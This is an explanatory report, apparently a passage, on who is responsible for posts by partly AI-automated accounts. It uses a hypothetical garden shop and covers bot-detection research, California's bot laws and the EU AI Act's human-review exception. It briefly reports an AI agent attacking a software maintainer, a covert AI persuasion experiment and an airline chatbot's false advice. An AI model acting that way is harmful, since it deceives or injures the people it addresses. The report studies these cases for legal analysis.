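# Who is responsible for what partly automated human-AI accounts say and do

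## What partly automated accounts are and what responsibility for them means

A partly automated account is an online account whose posts or actions come from an AI system and a person together. It may belong to a company answering its customers, a politician, a campaign group or a private individual. The AI system's part ranges from suggesting a few words to writing everything while a person watches. When such an account spreads a falsehood, insults somebody or gives dangerous advice, courts, platforms and the people affected have to decide who is responsible. They often disagree, partly because "responsible" has several meanings and partly because it is hard to tell how much the person did.

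A hypothetical shop that sells garden supplies uses a partly automated account to answer customers on social media. An AI system drafts 200 replies a day, and an employee approves or rejects each one after about five seconds. One morning she approves a reply that wrongly tells a customer a certain weedkiller is harmless to dogs, and the customer's dog falls ill. The account is not a bot in the ordinary sense, because a person approved the reply. But nobody at the shop wrote it, and probably nobody there read it properly.

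### Five levels of human involvement

The shop could have divided the work in other ways.

| Level of involvement | What the person does | In the shop's account |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with AI suggestions | Writes the text, taking or ignoring the words on offer | The employee types a reply and the software offers to finish her sentences |
| Editing an AI draft | Corrects, cuts and rewrites before publishing | She compares the draft with the product label and changes it |
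| Approving each item | Accepts or rejects finished text | She presses "approve" after five seconds |
| Standing instructions with a power to stop | Sets rules in advance and can halt the system | The owner tells the system to answer politely and looks in on Fridays |
| No involvement | Nothing, once the account is running | The system replies and nobody watches |

Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely; the levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver does less than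 the shop's employee, who sees every reply, because the agent contacts the approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.

Feng and colleagues argue that a system's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capabilities. The same AI model could be used in any row of the table. If they are right, somebody chose the shop's five-second check, which the technology did not require, and that person can be asked to explain the choice.

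They also give a reason not to rely much on an approval button. If consent is a simple click, an agent that needs a user's consent poses similar risks to one that can earn money by itself, though the second looks more dangerous. They list "meaningless rubber stamping", or approving output without examining its substance, as an open problem for designers. A related tendency is automation complacency, in which people watch an automated system less closely because it usually works. An employee who has seen thousands of sound replies about compost has little reason to slow down for the one about weedkiller, though experiments are needed to show how strong the tendency is.

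### What outsiders can see

An account can move between levels of automation while customers see the same name and picture. The employee might edit carefully on a quiet Monday, approve quickly on Saturday, and let the system run unsupervised during her holiday.

Researchers met this problem long before AI systems could write passable replies. In *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (2010), Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues used "cyborg" to mean a bot-assisted human or a human-assisted bot. They had in mind an owner who lets software post news items while he is away and occasionally steps in to talk to friends. Many of the cyborg accounts they studied belonged to companies, which used software to post most of the material and had a few employees deal with customers.

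Partly automated accounts, or cyborgs, are the hardest to classify. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) sorted 6,000 accounts by hand into equal groups of humans, bots and cyborgs, then trained a program on features such as the regularity of posting times, the devices used and the share of posts with links. The program was right 96.0% of the time and hardly ever confused a human with a bot. Its errors mostly involved cyborgs, 3.3% of which it classified as humans and 5.1% as bots. When run on more than 500,000 accounts, it classified 36.2% of them as cyborgs. The accuracy figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had excluded accounts they could not classify themselves. They also conceded that a strict policy could count a cyborg as a bot and a loose one could count it as a human, so the classification depends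 on which policy is chosen.

Human judges also had trouble identifying cyborgs. For *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015), two people separately labelled 1,000 Twitter accounts, and their rate of disagreement was 9.89% for cyborgs and 0.79% for humans. In an experiment with 30 bots, *Social Bots* (2017) found that the detection tools available at the time could not significantly distinguish hybrid bots from human users. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), Gorwa and Guilbeault thought the difficulty began with the concept, because nobody had settled how much automation turns a person into a cyborg, or how much human attention turns a bot into one. It was unclear, for example, whether the term covers somebody who schedules a week of posts in advance, or a broadcaster whose headlines go out automatically and are occasionally checked by an editor.

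Ng, Robertson and Carley (2024), in *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media*, dealt with the missing threshold by measuring change over time. They repeatedly scored 3.1 million Twitter users with a bot detector and called an account a cyborg if its label flipped between bot and human at least three times, with a large change in score. These users were the small share who appeared in every month of the collection. Cyborgs made up 15.85% of them in a set of posts about the coronavirus and 21.36% in a set about the 2020 US elections. The percentages depend on where the researchers put the cut-off, but the flips support the point that accounts, or at least their posting habits, do not stay at one level.

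Much of this work relied on behaviour, and the strongest single clue in Chu and colleagues' 2012 program was the regularity of posting times. Such clues would reveal little about the shop's account, because a person presses the button for every reply. The wording is not much more help. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) describes AI text as hard to tell from human text, a particular concern on social media, where posts are short and styles vary. Its classifiers did work on real accounts outside their training data, but even a perfect classifier would show a customer only that an AI system had produced the words, not whether the employee had checked the label.

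Political campaigns already work this way. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), many influence campaigns now have AI generate large amounts of material, which people then select, edit and post. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe a version they call "cyborg propaganda". A campaign's app sends each supporter a different AI-written message in something like the supporter's own style, and the supporter posts it from a real, verified account. Taking part, they write, "shifts from authorship to ratification". One such product, LogiVote, has had confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

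Kunst and colleagues also set out the case for such tools, which is that people may sincerely hold an opinion but lack the skill to phrase it, and that a supporter who rewrites the draft is a co-author. This defence depends on supporters editing drafts rather than just approving them, and Kunst and colleagues judge that the commercial products favour quick approval. Part of their evidence is the vendors' advertising, which is a better guide to what the companies promise than to how supporters use the tools.

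### The parties

Five parties matter in most disputes. The account operator, here the shop, sets up the account and decides how to use AI in it. The reviewer, here the employee, checks what the AI writes before it goes out. The developer built the AI system, and the platform hosts the account. The fifth party is the person harmed, here the customer with the sick dog. A private individual who approves her own AI-written posts is both operator and reviewer. In the campaigns that Kunst and colleagues describe, the operator's role is split between the supporter, who owns the account, and the campaign, which decides what the AI system writes for it.

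The list does not include the AI system itself. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) observe that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They also deny that such systems are moral agents, because AI systems cannot choose to act differently. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-price flight. According to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline lost in 2024 and had to compensate the passenger, because it was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

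That leaves the people and companies, who can blame each other. Index on Censorship quotes Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, as saying that developers must take responsibility because they design the chatbot, build it and choose its training data. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, finds it hard to see how an engineer could be liable for text that depends so heavily on the user's prompts. Their disagreement is about how far the developer could foresee and shape a particular output. This may differ between a general-purpose model and a product sold to answer questions about weedkiller.

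### Five meanings of "responsible"

Most writers on the subject start from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished several senses of "responsibility". Five senses are useful for partly automated accounts: having caused the harm, deserving blame, owing compensation, having to explain, and having to disclose the use of AI.

**Causing the harm** is the easiest to satisfy. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The draft, the employee's click and the shop's choice of setup all count as causes, so causation alone cannot settle who is to blame.

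**Deserving blame** requires more. According to Porter and colleagues, a person must have been able in practice to act differently, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The employee could have pressed "reject", but Porter and colleagues also hold that a duty should be achievable with the person's abilities and support. If the shop gave her 17 minutes for 200 drafts and no product labels to consult, much of the fault lies with whoever designed her job. It would be a mistake to make her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, or to conclude too quickly that there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame.

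**Owing compensation** is a legal matter, and a person can owe it without having done anything blameworthy. Under negligence law, someone who owes others a duty of care must pay if breaching it causes harm of the kind the duty covers. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product no matter how careful it was. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong (Nolo, *Respondeat Superior Definition*). *What's my role?* (2024) adds that a party can be liable in this way without having contributed to the harm at all. So if the employee was negligent, the customer can usually seek compensation from the shop instead of from her.

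In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal initiative whose statements do not bind courts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which deals with unintended harm. It concludes, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), that the existing law of contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime. A business cannot escape responsibility for a falsehood on the grounds that a chatbot produced it, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. In England and Wales, at least, the shop is therefore more likely to be liable than the company whose model it uses.

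Someone who has done nothing wrong can still **have to explain** what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability, which is deserving blame, from accountability, which is a duty to give others one's reasons. AI can weaken accountability even where nobody is culpable; their example is a doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient. Similarly, if the employee is asked why the shop called the weedkiller harmless, she can say only that the draft looked all right. If she had edited it, she could say which label she had read.

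**Having to disclose** the use of AI, like having to explain, can arise even when nobody has been harmed. The shop could send 200 accurate replies under the employee's first name and still breach a rule that customers must know when AI wrote the answer. Labelling a reply "written with AI" would not remove the other duties, such as the duty to pay the vet.

### What the cases test

Eight cases test different parts of this scheme. California's bot disclosure law raises the question of whether a duty written for bots covers an account that a person helps to run. The European Union's AI Act has an exception for AI text that a human has reviewed, which raises the question of how much review is enough, and whether five seconds would be. The covert persuasion experiment on Reddit raises the question of whether human checking can make up for hiding the AI from the people it addresses.

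The case of Truth Terminal, an AI character with a human curator, raises the question of whether choosing what a machine publishes makes a person answerable for its words. The case of the AI agent that attacked a software maintainer raises the question of what an operator owes for conduct he did not approve item by item. Lawyers who file AI-drafted papers have signed them, and their cases show what happens when the reviewer has a professional duty to check. Ghostwriting allows a comparison without a machine, since people have long put their names to words that others wrote. The Tesla Autopilot verdict concerns a car rather than an account, but the jury had to divide the damages between a person who was supposed to be supervising and the company that built the system, which few courts have yet done for online accounts.

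## California's bot disclosure law and the accounts it leaves out

In 2018 California became the first US state to pass a law on undisclosed bots. The law, Senate Bill 1001, has been in force since July 1, 2019. It followed reports that foreign agents had used social media to influence the 2016 presidential election. Legislators also worried about software that inflated follower counts and posted reviews. The act prohibits some uses of bots to deceive people about a sale or a vote. Whether it could apply to the garden shop's account depends largely on how a court would read the act's definition of a bot.

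### What the act prohibits

Under the act, published as the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), a bot is an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". Using one is illegal only if the user:

- communicates or interacts with another person in California online;
- intends to mislead that person about the account's artificial identity;
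- does so to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication; and
- aims to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Disclosure is a complete defence under the act, provided it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot. The lawyer Richard Schwartz, in ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), thought that the word "bot" in the account's name or biography would probably be enough. Other laws still apply, so using a labelled bot to lie about a product can lead to a fraud claim.

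The two requirements about deception exclude honest mistakes. The shop's reply about the weedkiller was false, but nobody there knew it, so the act would not apply even if no employee had been involved. The customer would have to rely on negligence or another part of the law. The act is harder to apply to an undisclosed bot that tells customers only true things. Its operator would be hiding the fact that it is a bot, but perhaps not deceiving anybody about the "content" of the messages, a word the act does not define.

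Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers customer service bots. AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* says it excludes bots that only help people pay a bill or use a product, because those bots do not encourage a purchase. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, report that the act has generally been read to include any customer service bot. The first reading is closer to the act's text, though both could cover a reply to somebody who is still deciding whether to buy the weedkiller.

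The duty falls on whoever uses the bot, usually the account operator. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review*, notes that the act creates no liability for people who build bots that others use unlawfully. The act also imposes no duty on service providers of online platforms.

### How much human involvement takes an account outside the definition

The bill originally defined a bot as an automated account "designed to mimic or behave like the account of a person". An amendment that the California Legislature recorded on August 24, 2018 replaced this test of how the account appears to other people with a test of how its posts are produced, which outsiders usually cannot see. The present wording gives these results for the shop's account.

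| Level of involvement | Is the account a bot under SB 1001? |
|---|---|
| Writing with AI suggestions | No. The employee composes and posts each reply |
| Editing an AI draft | Almost certainly not, if she changes the substance |
| Approving each item | Unclear. She causes each reply to appear but writes none of it |
| Standing instructions with a power to stop | Probably. The owner's Friday visits affect few replies |
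| No involvement | Yes |

Accounts whose replies an employee approves are hard to classify because a post can be "the result of" a person in more than one sense. On one reading, it is enough that the reply would not have appeared without her click, so the account falls outside the definition, however little she read. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "result", but it would let any operator escape the act by adding an approval button. On the other reading, a person must have shaped the words, so the account remains a bot despite her 200 clicks a day. This fits better with the aim of telling people when a machine is addressing them.

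Commentators have not settled the point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organisation that negotiated changes to the bill, wrote that the definition excludes scheduled tweets and vacation responders. A person writes those messages and software sends them, whereas the shop's employee sends text that software wrote. *I Smell a Bot* says only that the definition allows some direct human control. The act also defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that everything its software posts is the result of a person, namely the company. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because hardly any company's bot would then count as a bot.

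"Substantially all" is no clearer, because the act gives no percentage and no period over which to count. If the employee writes 20 of the 200 daily replies herself and the system sends the other 180 alone, the act does not specify whether 90% is enough. Schwartz suggests that a customer service account may fall outside the definition if an employee takes over after a few automated questions. Renée DiResta, in *A New Law Makes Bots Identify Themselves* (2019), describes malicious accounts that software runs to build up a history before a human operator takes over for the influence operation. Because the definition concerns the whole account, a customer who received a fully automated reply might have no complaint under the act if employees wrote enough of the other replies.

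The act probably covers bots on websites of any size, although EFF and Schwartz both described it as limited to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the prohibition does not use. The August amendment added the threshold but also deleted "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot. Under the final text, a chat window on the shop's own website is "online", just as its social media account is.

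### Enforcement

The act contains no penalty and does not specify who may enforce it. Stricke (2020) writes in *People v. Robots* that most criticism of the act concerns this gap, and proposes suing violators under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of deceit. Schwartz also doubted that courts would let private people sue under the act itself, but thought a violation could support an unfair competition claim. Such claims may explain why AdExchanger mentions private suits and a $2,500 penalty per violation, neither of which appears in the act. Misled voters would have more trouble suing than misled customers, because it is hard to prove what a voter has lost.

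No widely reported court ruling has interpreted the definition of a bot. The closest enforcement case is probably the July 2024 lawsuit against NGL Labs, the maker of an app for anonymous messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought it with the Los Angeles County district attorney. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that the company sent users millions of automated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, such as "I know what you did", and then sold them subscriptions by promising to reveal the sender. The complaint describes California's claims as brought under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *NGL Labs Charged in Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2024) put the expected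 civil penalties and restitution at $5 million.

The NGL messages would also have raised the question of what counts as "the result of a person", since the company devised more than 1,000 of them in advance and software sent them out. The company's disclosure was poor. In about August 2022 it added a line attributing the messages to "team NGL", but one of its founders remarked that people did not take this to mean that a bot had written to them.

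A law about bots cannot help people whom other humans deceive in the same way. Goldman's *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* discusses a lawsuit by subscribers who said they had paid to talk to creators on OnlyFans but had reached hired "chatters" impersonating the creators. A federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 but allowed the subscribers to amend their complaint. If the chatters had been approving AI drafts, they would have been in the same uncertain position as the shop's employee.

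### AB 410 and human oversight

Assembly Bill 410, which Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have kept SB 1001's prohibition and added a general disclosure duty that did not depend on intent, knowing deception, or a sale or vote. Its last version, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), would also have redefined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could believe was human. Substantially all of the bot's actions or posts also had to be the outputs of generative AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025). Anyone using such a bot would have had to ensure that it disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

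Under this definition, the shop's account would have been a bot because the AI system writes its replies, no matter who sends them. But the new duties applied only to somebody who used a bot "to autonomously communicate" with another person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) explains that Wilson agreed to this limit to exempt bots with "some form of human oversight". So the employee's approvals would probably have exempted the shop from the general duty to disclose.

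The bill did not define "autonomously" or set a minimum for oversight, so "some form of human oversight" might include an owner who checks the account once a week. The committee compared the exemption to AB 3030, a 2024 California law under which an AI-generated message to a patient needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read or reviewed it. AB 3030 is stricter because it specifies who must do the checking and requires that person to look at the message.

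The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it in the Senate. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), a Senate committee then held it under submission on August 29, 2025, which kept it from a vote of the full Senate.

### The free-speech objection

Requiring bots to carry a label raises a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. In May 2018 EFF urged SB 1001's author to withdraw the bill on constitutional grounds. The original bill covered bots regardless of their purpose, including parodies and art projects, and EFF argued that bots often carry the speech of real people. A label can also lead readers to discount a speaker, which EFF thought could be as harmful "as if you were forbidden from speaking in the first place". And if every bot needs a label, people may demand proof that an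 unlabelled account belongs to a human, which would make it harder to stay anonymous. EFF welcomed the final act after legislators limited it to sales and votes, but objected again when AB 410 proposed a general duty to disclose bots.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a bot could still say anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. It also relied on a 2024 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology makes outputs less directly connected to human choices. The connection is less direct for a generative system than for a simple question-and-answer bot, because programmers write the simple bot's answers but do not decide what the generative system will say.

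*I Smell a Bot* also expected SB 1001 to survive a First Amendment challenge, comparing it to the rules on disclosing who pays for political advertisements. The opponents' best precedent is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*, in which the Supreme Court applied its strictest test to disclosures that North Carolina required of charity fundraisers. *I Smell a Bot* considers a bot label less burdensome than those disclosures and more like identification.

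The committee's reply is weakest for accounts in which people do much of the work. The committee accepted that when individuals carefully craft AI output to reflect their own views, the output may convey their ideas. A resident who rewrites an AI draft about a local election has a much better free-speech claim than a company whose system posts alone. Exempting accounts with human oversight therefore makes a disclosure law easier to defend in court, but unless the law specifies how much oversight is needed, it also exempts accounts where a person merely rubber-stamps the posts.

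### AB 1609 and large businesses

On September 28, 2026, the governor signed AB 1609, which covers only customer service. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, so the garden shop is too small. The law sets no start date, so California's default applies, which is January 1 of the year after signing, or January 1, 2027. The text also uses that date when it limits which service channels a business must offer.

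The law defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and serves customers in connection with the sale or delivery of goods or services. A large business may not represent such a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled into thinking it was human, the business must also clearly disclose that it is not. Neither rule requires proof of intent to deceive. Customers must be able to request a human agent, and the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day.

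The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but only public prosecutors can bring a case. By contrast, National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) reports that SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, has allowed private lawsuits since January 2026.

AB 1609 does not mention replies that staff review. If a garden chain large enough to be covered used the shop's system, a prosecutor could argue that the AI system was still producing the responses and that the definition has no exception for responses that an employee approves. The chain could answer that the AI system only drafted replies for an employee, who was the one serving the customer. The text gives the second argument some support, because it defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct customer service and does not require that person to write anything.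 On that reading, the chain could connect a customer who asked for a human to an employee who approves the chatbot's next answer after five seconds.

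## The European Union's exception for AI text that a human has reviewed

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in the European Union. Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, sets out when people must be told that they are talking to an AI system or reading its output. Two of its duties depend on what a human did: one covers conversations, and the other covers published text on matters of public interest, with an explicit exception for text that a human has reviewed. The EU therefore has to decide how much a person must do before an account no longer has to disclose that a machine wrote its words, a question California's 2018 act did not answer.

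The text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, does not define review. Most of the detail comes from *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which the Commission, the EU's executive body, dated July 20, 2026. The guidelines do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a ruling could change any of the tests that follow.

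### Who owes the duties

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and deployers must label AI text on matters of public interest. If the garden shop does business in the EU and buys its drafting software from another company, that company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop had its own chatbot built and ran it under its own name, it would be both.

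The Commission does not regard staff who work under a company's instructions and control as separate deployers. A fine for a missing label would therefore fall on the shop, which set the five-second pace, and not on the employee who presses "approve". A platform that only hosts the account is not a deployer either.

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no labelling duty. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, counts anyone who regularly earns money from the activity as a professional. Posting deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video) on social media in a personal capacity is exempt. The draft guidelines seem to have been stricter, since Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, understood them to cover some deepfakes on matters of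 public interest even when a private individual spread them. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, consider the personal exemption the most consequential one because it removes the labelling duty from privately made deepfakes that go viral.

The exemption also matters for what Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", campaigns in which supporters post AI-written messages from their own accounts. A supporter acting alone would be exempt. But the Commission treats people who act on behalf of a professional deployer as covered by that deployer's duties, and the campaign decides what its app writes. A regulator could make a good argument that the campaign must label the messages or have them properly reviewed, though the campaign could reply that each supporter freely chose to post.

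The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a shop with an annual turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

### Replies in a conversation

Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers only direct interaction. If an employee uses AI to help her write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee and needs no notice. But the European Commission warns that providers should not use the mere possibility of human intervention or review to avoid the duty. A notice would still be needed if a shop owner just checked in on Fridays.

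When a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the Commission requires it to disclose which replies come from AI, unless they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". This test applies to each reply, whereas California's definition of a bot concerns the whole account. If the employee wrote 20 of the day's 200 replies herself, the other 180 would still need a notice or a proper review.

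It is unclear whether her approvals are enough. She sends every reply, which is more than just being able to review them. However, the guidelines do not define "properly" in this passage, and it is debatable whether someone who spends five seconds on each answer is the customer's main interlocutor. If "properly" means what the Commission requires of people who review published text, she does not meet that standard.

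The duty is also awkward to carry out because the software company has to build in the notice, but whether it is needed depends on what the shop's employee does after the software is sold. A cautious provider could switch the notice on by default and let a shop remove it only for replies that staff have reviewed. The Commission similarly recommends that if a provider cannot tell in advance whether an AI agent will deal with people directly, it should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

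The Commission says that agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that emails a supplier for the shop would have to identify itself as an AI system and name the shop. The Commission says this is needed to make clear who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. But Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, so a court might decide that the Commission has added a duty the law does not contain.

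### Review and responsibility for published text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, which excludes private messages. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety. The rule usually doesn't cover advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about health or consumer safety. If the shop posted publicly about which weedkillers are safe around dogs, the post would probably need a label, while a post about its Easter opening hours would not. It is less clear whether a public reply to one customer needs a label, because its purpose may be to inform her and not the public.

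The deployer can leave out the label if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body actually uses its power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy and "cursory editorial approval" are not enough.

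Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission adds that the name and contact details of whoever holds it should be publicly available and easy to find. Listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough, although the Commission says elsewhere that people often do not read terms of use.

The review must also cover the final version, so the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has signed off. For example, if the employee checks a post stating that a weedkiller is "safe for dogs once dry" and the software then shortens it to "safe for dogs", the exception doesn't cover the new post because she reviewed a different claim.

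In one of the Commission's examples, AI generates public safety warnings and a public official approves them before they go out, under the responsibility of a civil protection agency. The Commission accepts this as sufficient. The agency is easy to identify and the official presumably knows the subject, but the word "approves" leaves unclear what the official did. In a flood, the official may have only a minute to review a warning, and would have to spend it checking facts such as the river level and the streets at risk to satisfy the Commission's definition. The example therefore cannot mean that any approval by an official is enough.

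An AI-generated article also needs a label if a second AI system reviews and edits it and a human editor then makes only a superficial grammar check. The exception depends on a human engaging with the substance and not on accuracy alone, so it doesn't apply even if the second system catches more factual errors than a tired editor would.

The Commission also accepts AI-generated sustainability reports on a listed company's website if professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed them. The review need not be independent, since the reviewers work for the company whose environmental record they are checking. They can correct a wrong emissions figure, but they have little reason to object to a flattering description of a poor year. Readers of an unlabelled report can infer at most that a competent person checked it.

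Applied to the shop, the guidelines give roughly these results:

| Level of involvement | Private reply to a customer | Public post about weedkillers and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with AI suggestions | No notice | Probably no label, if she checks the facts |
| Editing an AI draft | No notice, if she reviews and sends it | No label, if she checks the facts and the shop takes editorial responsibility |
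| Approving each item after five seconds | Probably a notice | Label |
| Standing instructions with a power to stop | Notice | Label |
| No involvement | Notice | Label |

Reviewing the texts properly would be expensive for the shop. Even at two minutes each, which is quick for comparing a draft with a product label, 200 texts would take the employee six hours and 40 minutes instead of 17 minutes. Labelling the texts as AI-generated costs almost nothing, so an honest operator with many texts will usually do that instead.

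### Why deepfakes still need a label

The review exception does not apply to deepfakes, although they can serve the same purposes as text. If the shop published a realistic AI-generated video of a dog playing on a lawn treated with one of its products, the video would need a label even if the employee had confirmed that the product is harmless. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need a lighter form of disclosure, and there is an exception for law enforcement.

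This difference is hard to reconcile with the stated purpose of labelling. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that labels are meant to inform people about content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review can make a text more trustworthy but does not change its origin, so any interest readers have in knowing that origin is the same whether or not an editor checked the facts.

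One defence of the exception is that text and video mislead people in different ways. Viewers may take a realistic AI-generated video as evidence that something happened in front of a camera, and human review doesn't make that true. Readers of an article mostly rely on its publisher and don't expect to know who drafted each sentence. On this view, a publisher who checks a text and accepts legal responsibility for it has given readers what they normally rely on. The argument works for a newspaper with an editor and a reputation, but less well for an account that looks personal, because its followers may care a great deal whether the named person wrote the words.

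### The older rule on automated decisions

European law had dealt with token human involvement before the AI Act. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a loan is the usual example. The article would not normally cover a post about weedkiller, but as with the AI Act, a company might try to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer decides.

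Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require human oversight of a decision to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. This is stricter than the AI Act guidelines in one respect. Those guidelines require knowledge and judgement for human review, but mention authority only in their definition of editorial control. An employee who understood weedkillers but had no power to reject a draft might therefore count as a reviewer under the AI Act guidelines, but not under the data protection ones.

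Courts have also examined whether claimed human involvement was real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found against Uber on this point because it had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that people would lack legal protection,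 because the bank could not explain how the score was produced and SCHUFA said it had decided nothing.

In SCHUFA, the court considered how far the human's choice depended on the machine's output. By similar reasoning, the shop's rejection rate would be relevant. If the employee approved 199 of every 200 drafts, the software would in effect decide what the shop published, though a high approval rate may also mean that the drafts are good. The comparison is also limited because SCHUFA moved responsibility towards the company that produced the score, whereas the duty to label text stays with the deployer even if the software is at fault.

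The UK, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, put the regulators' idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A minister can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The act also loosened the restriction on automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, so in many cases the test now determines whether people get safeguards, such as a right to contest the decision, rather than whether the decision is allowed.

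### Whether regulators can verify the review

A strict definition of review achieves little if nobody can check whether a review took place. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The authorities' work depends partly on the code of practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on June 10, 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on July 8 and 9, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, the European Commission (2026) reports. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed the section for providers, and the signatories of the labelling section include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola and several news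 sites.

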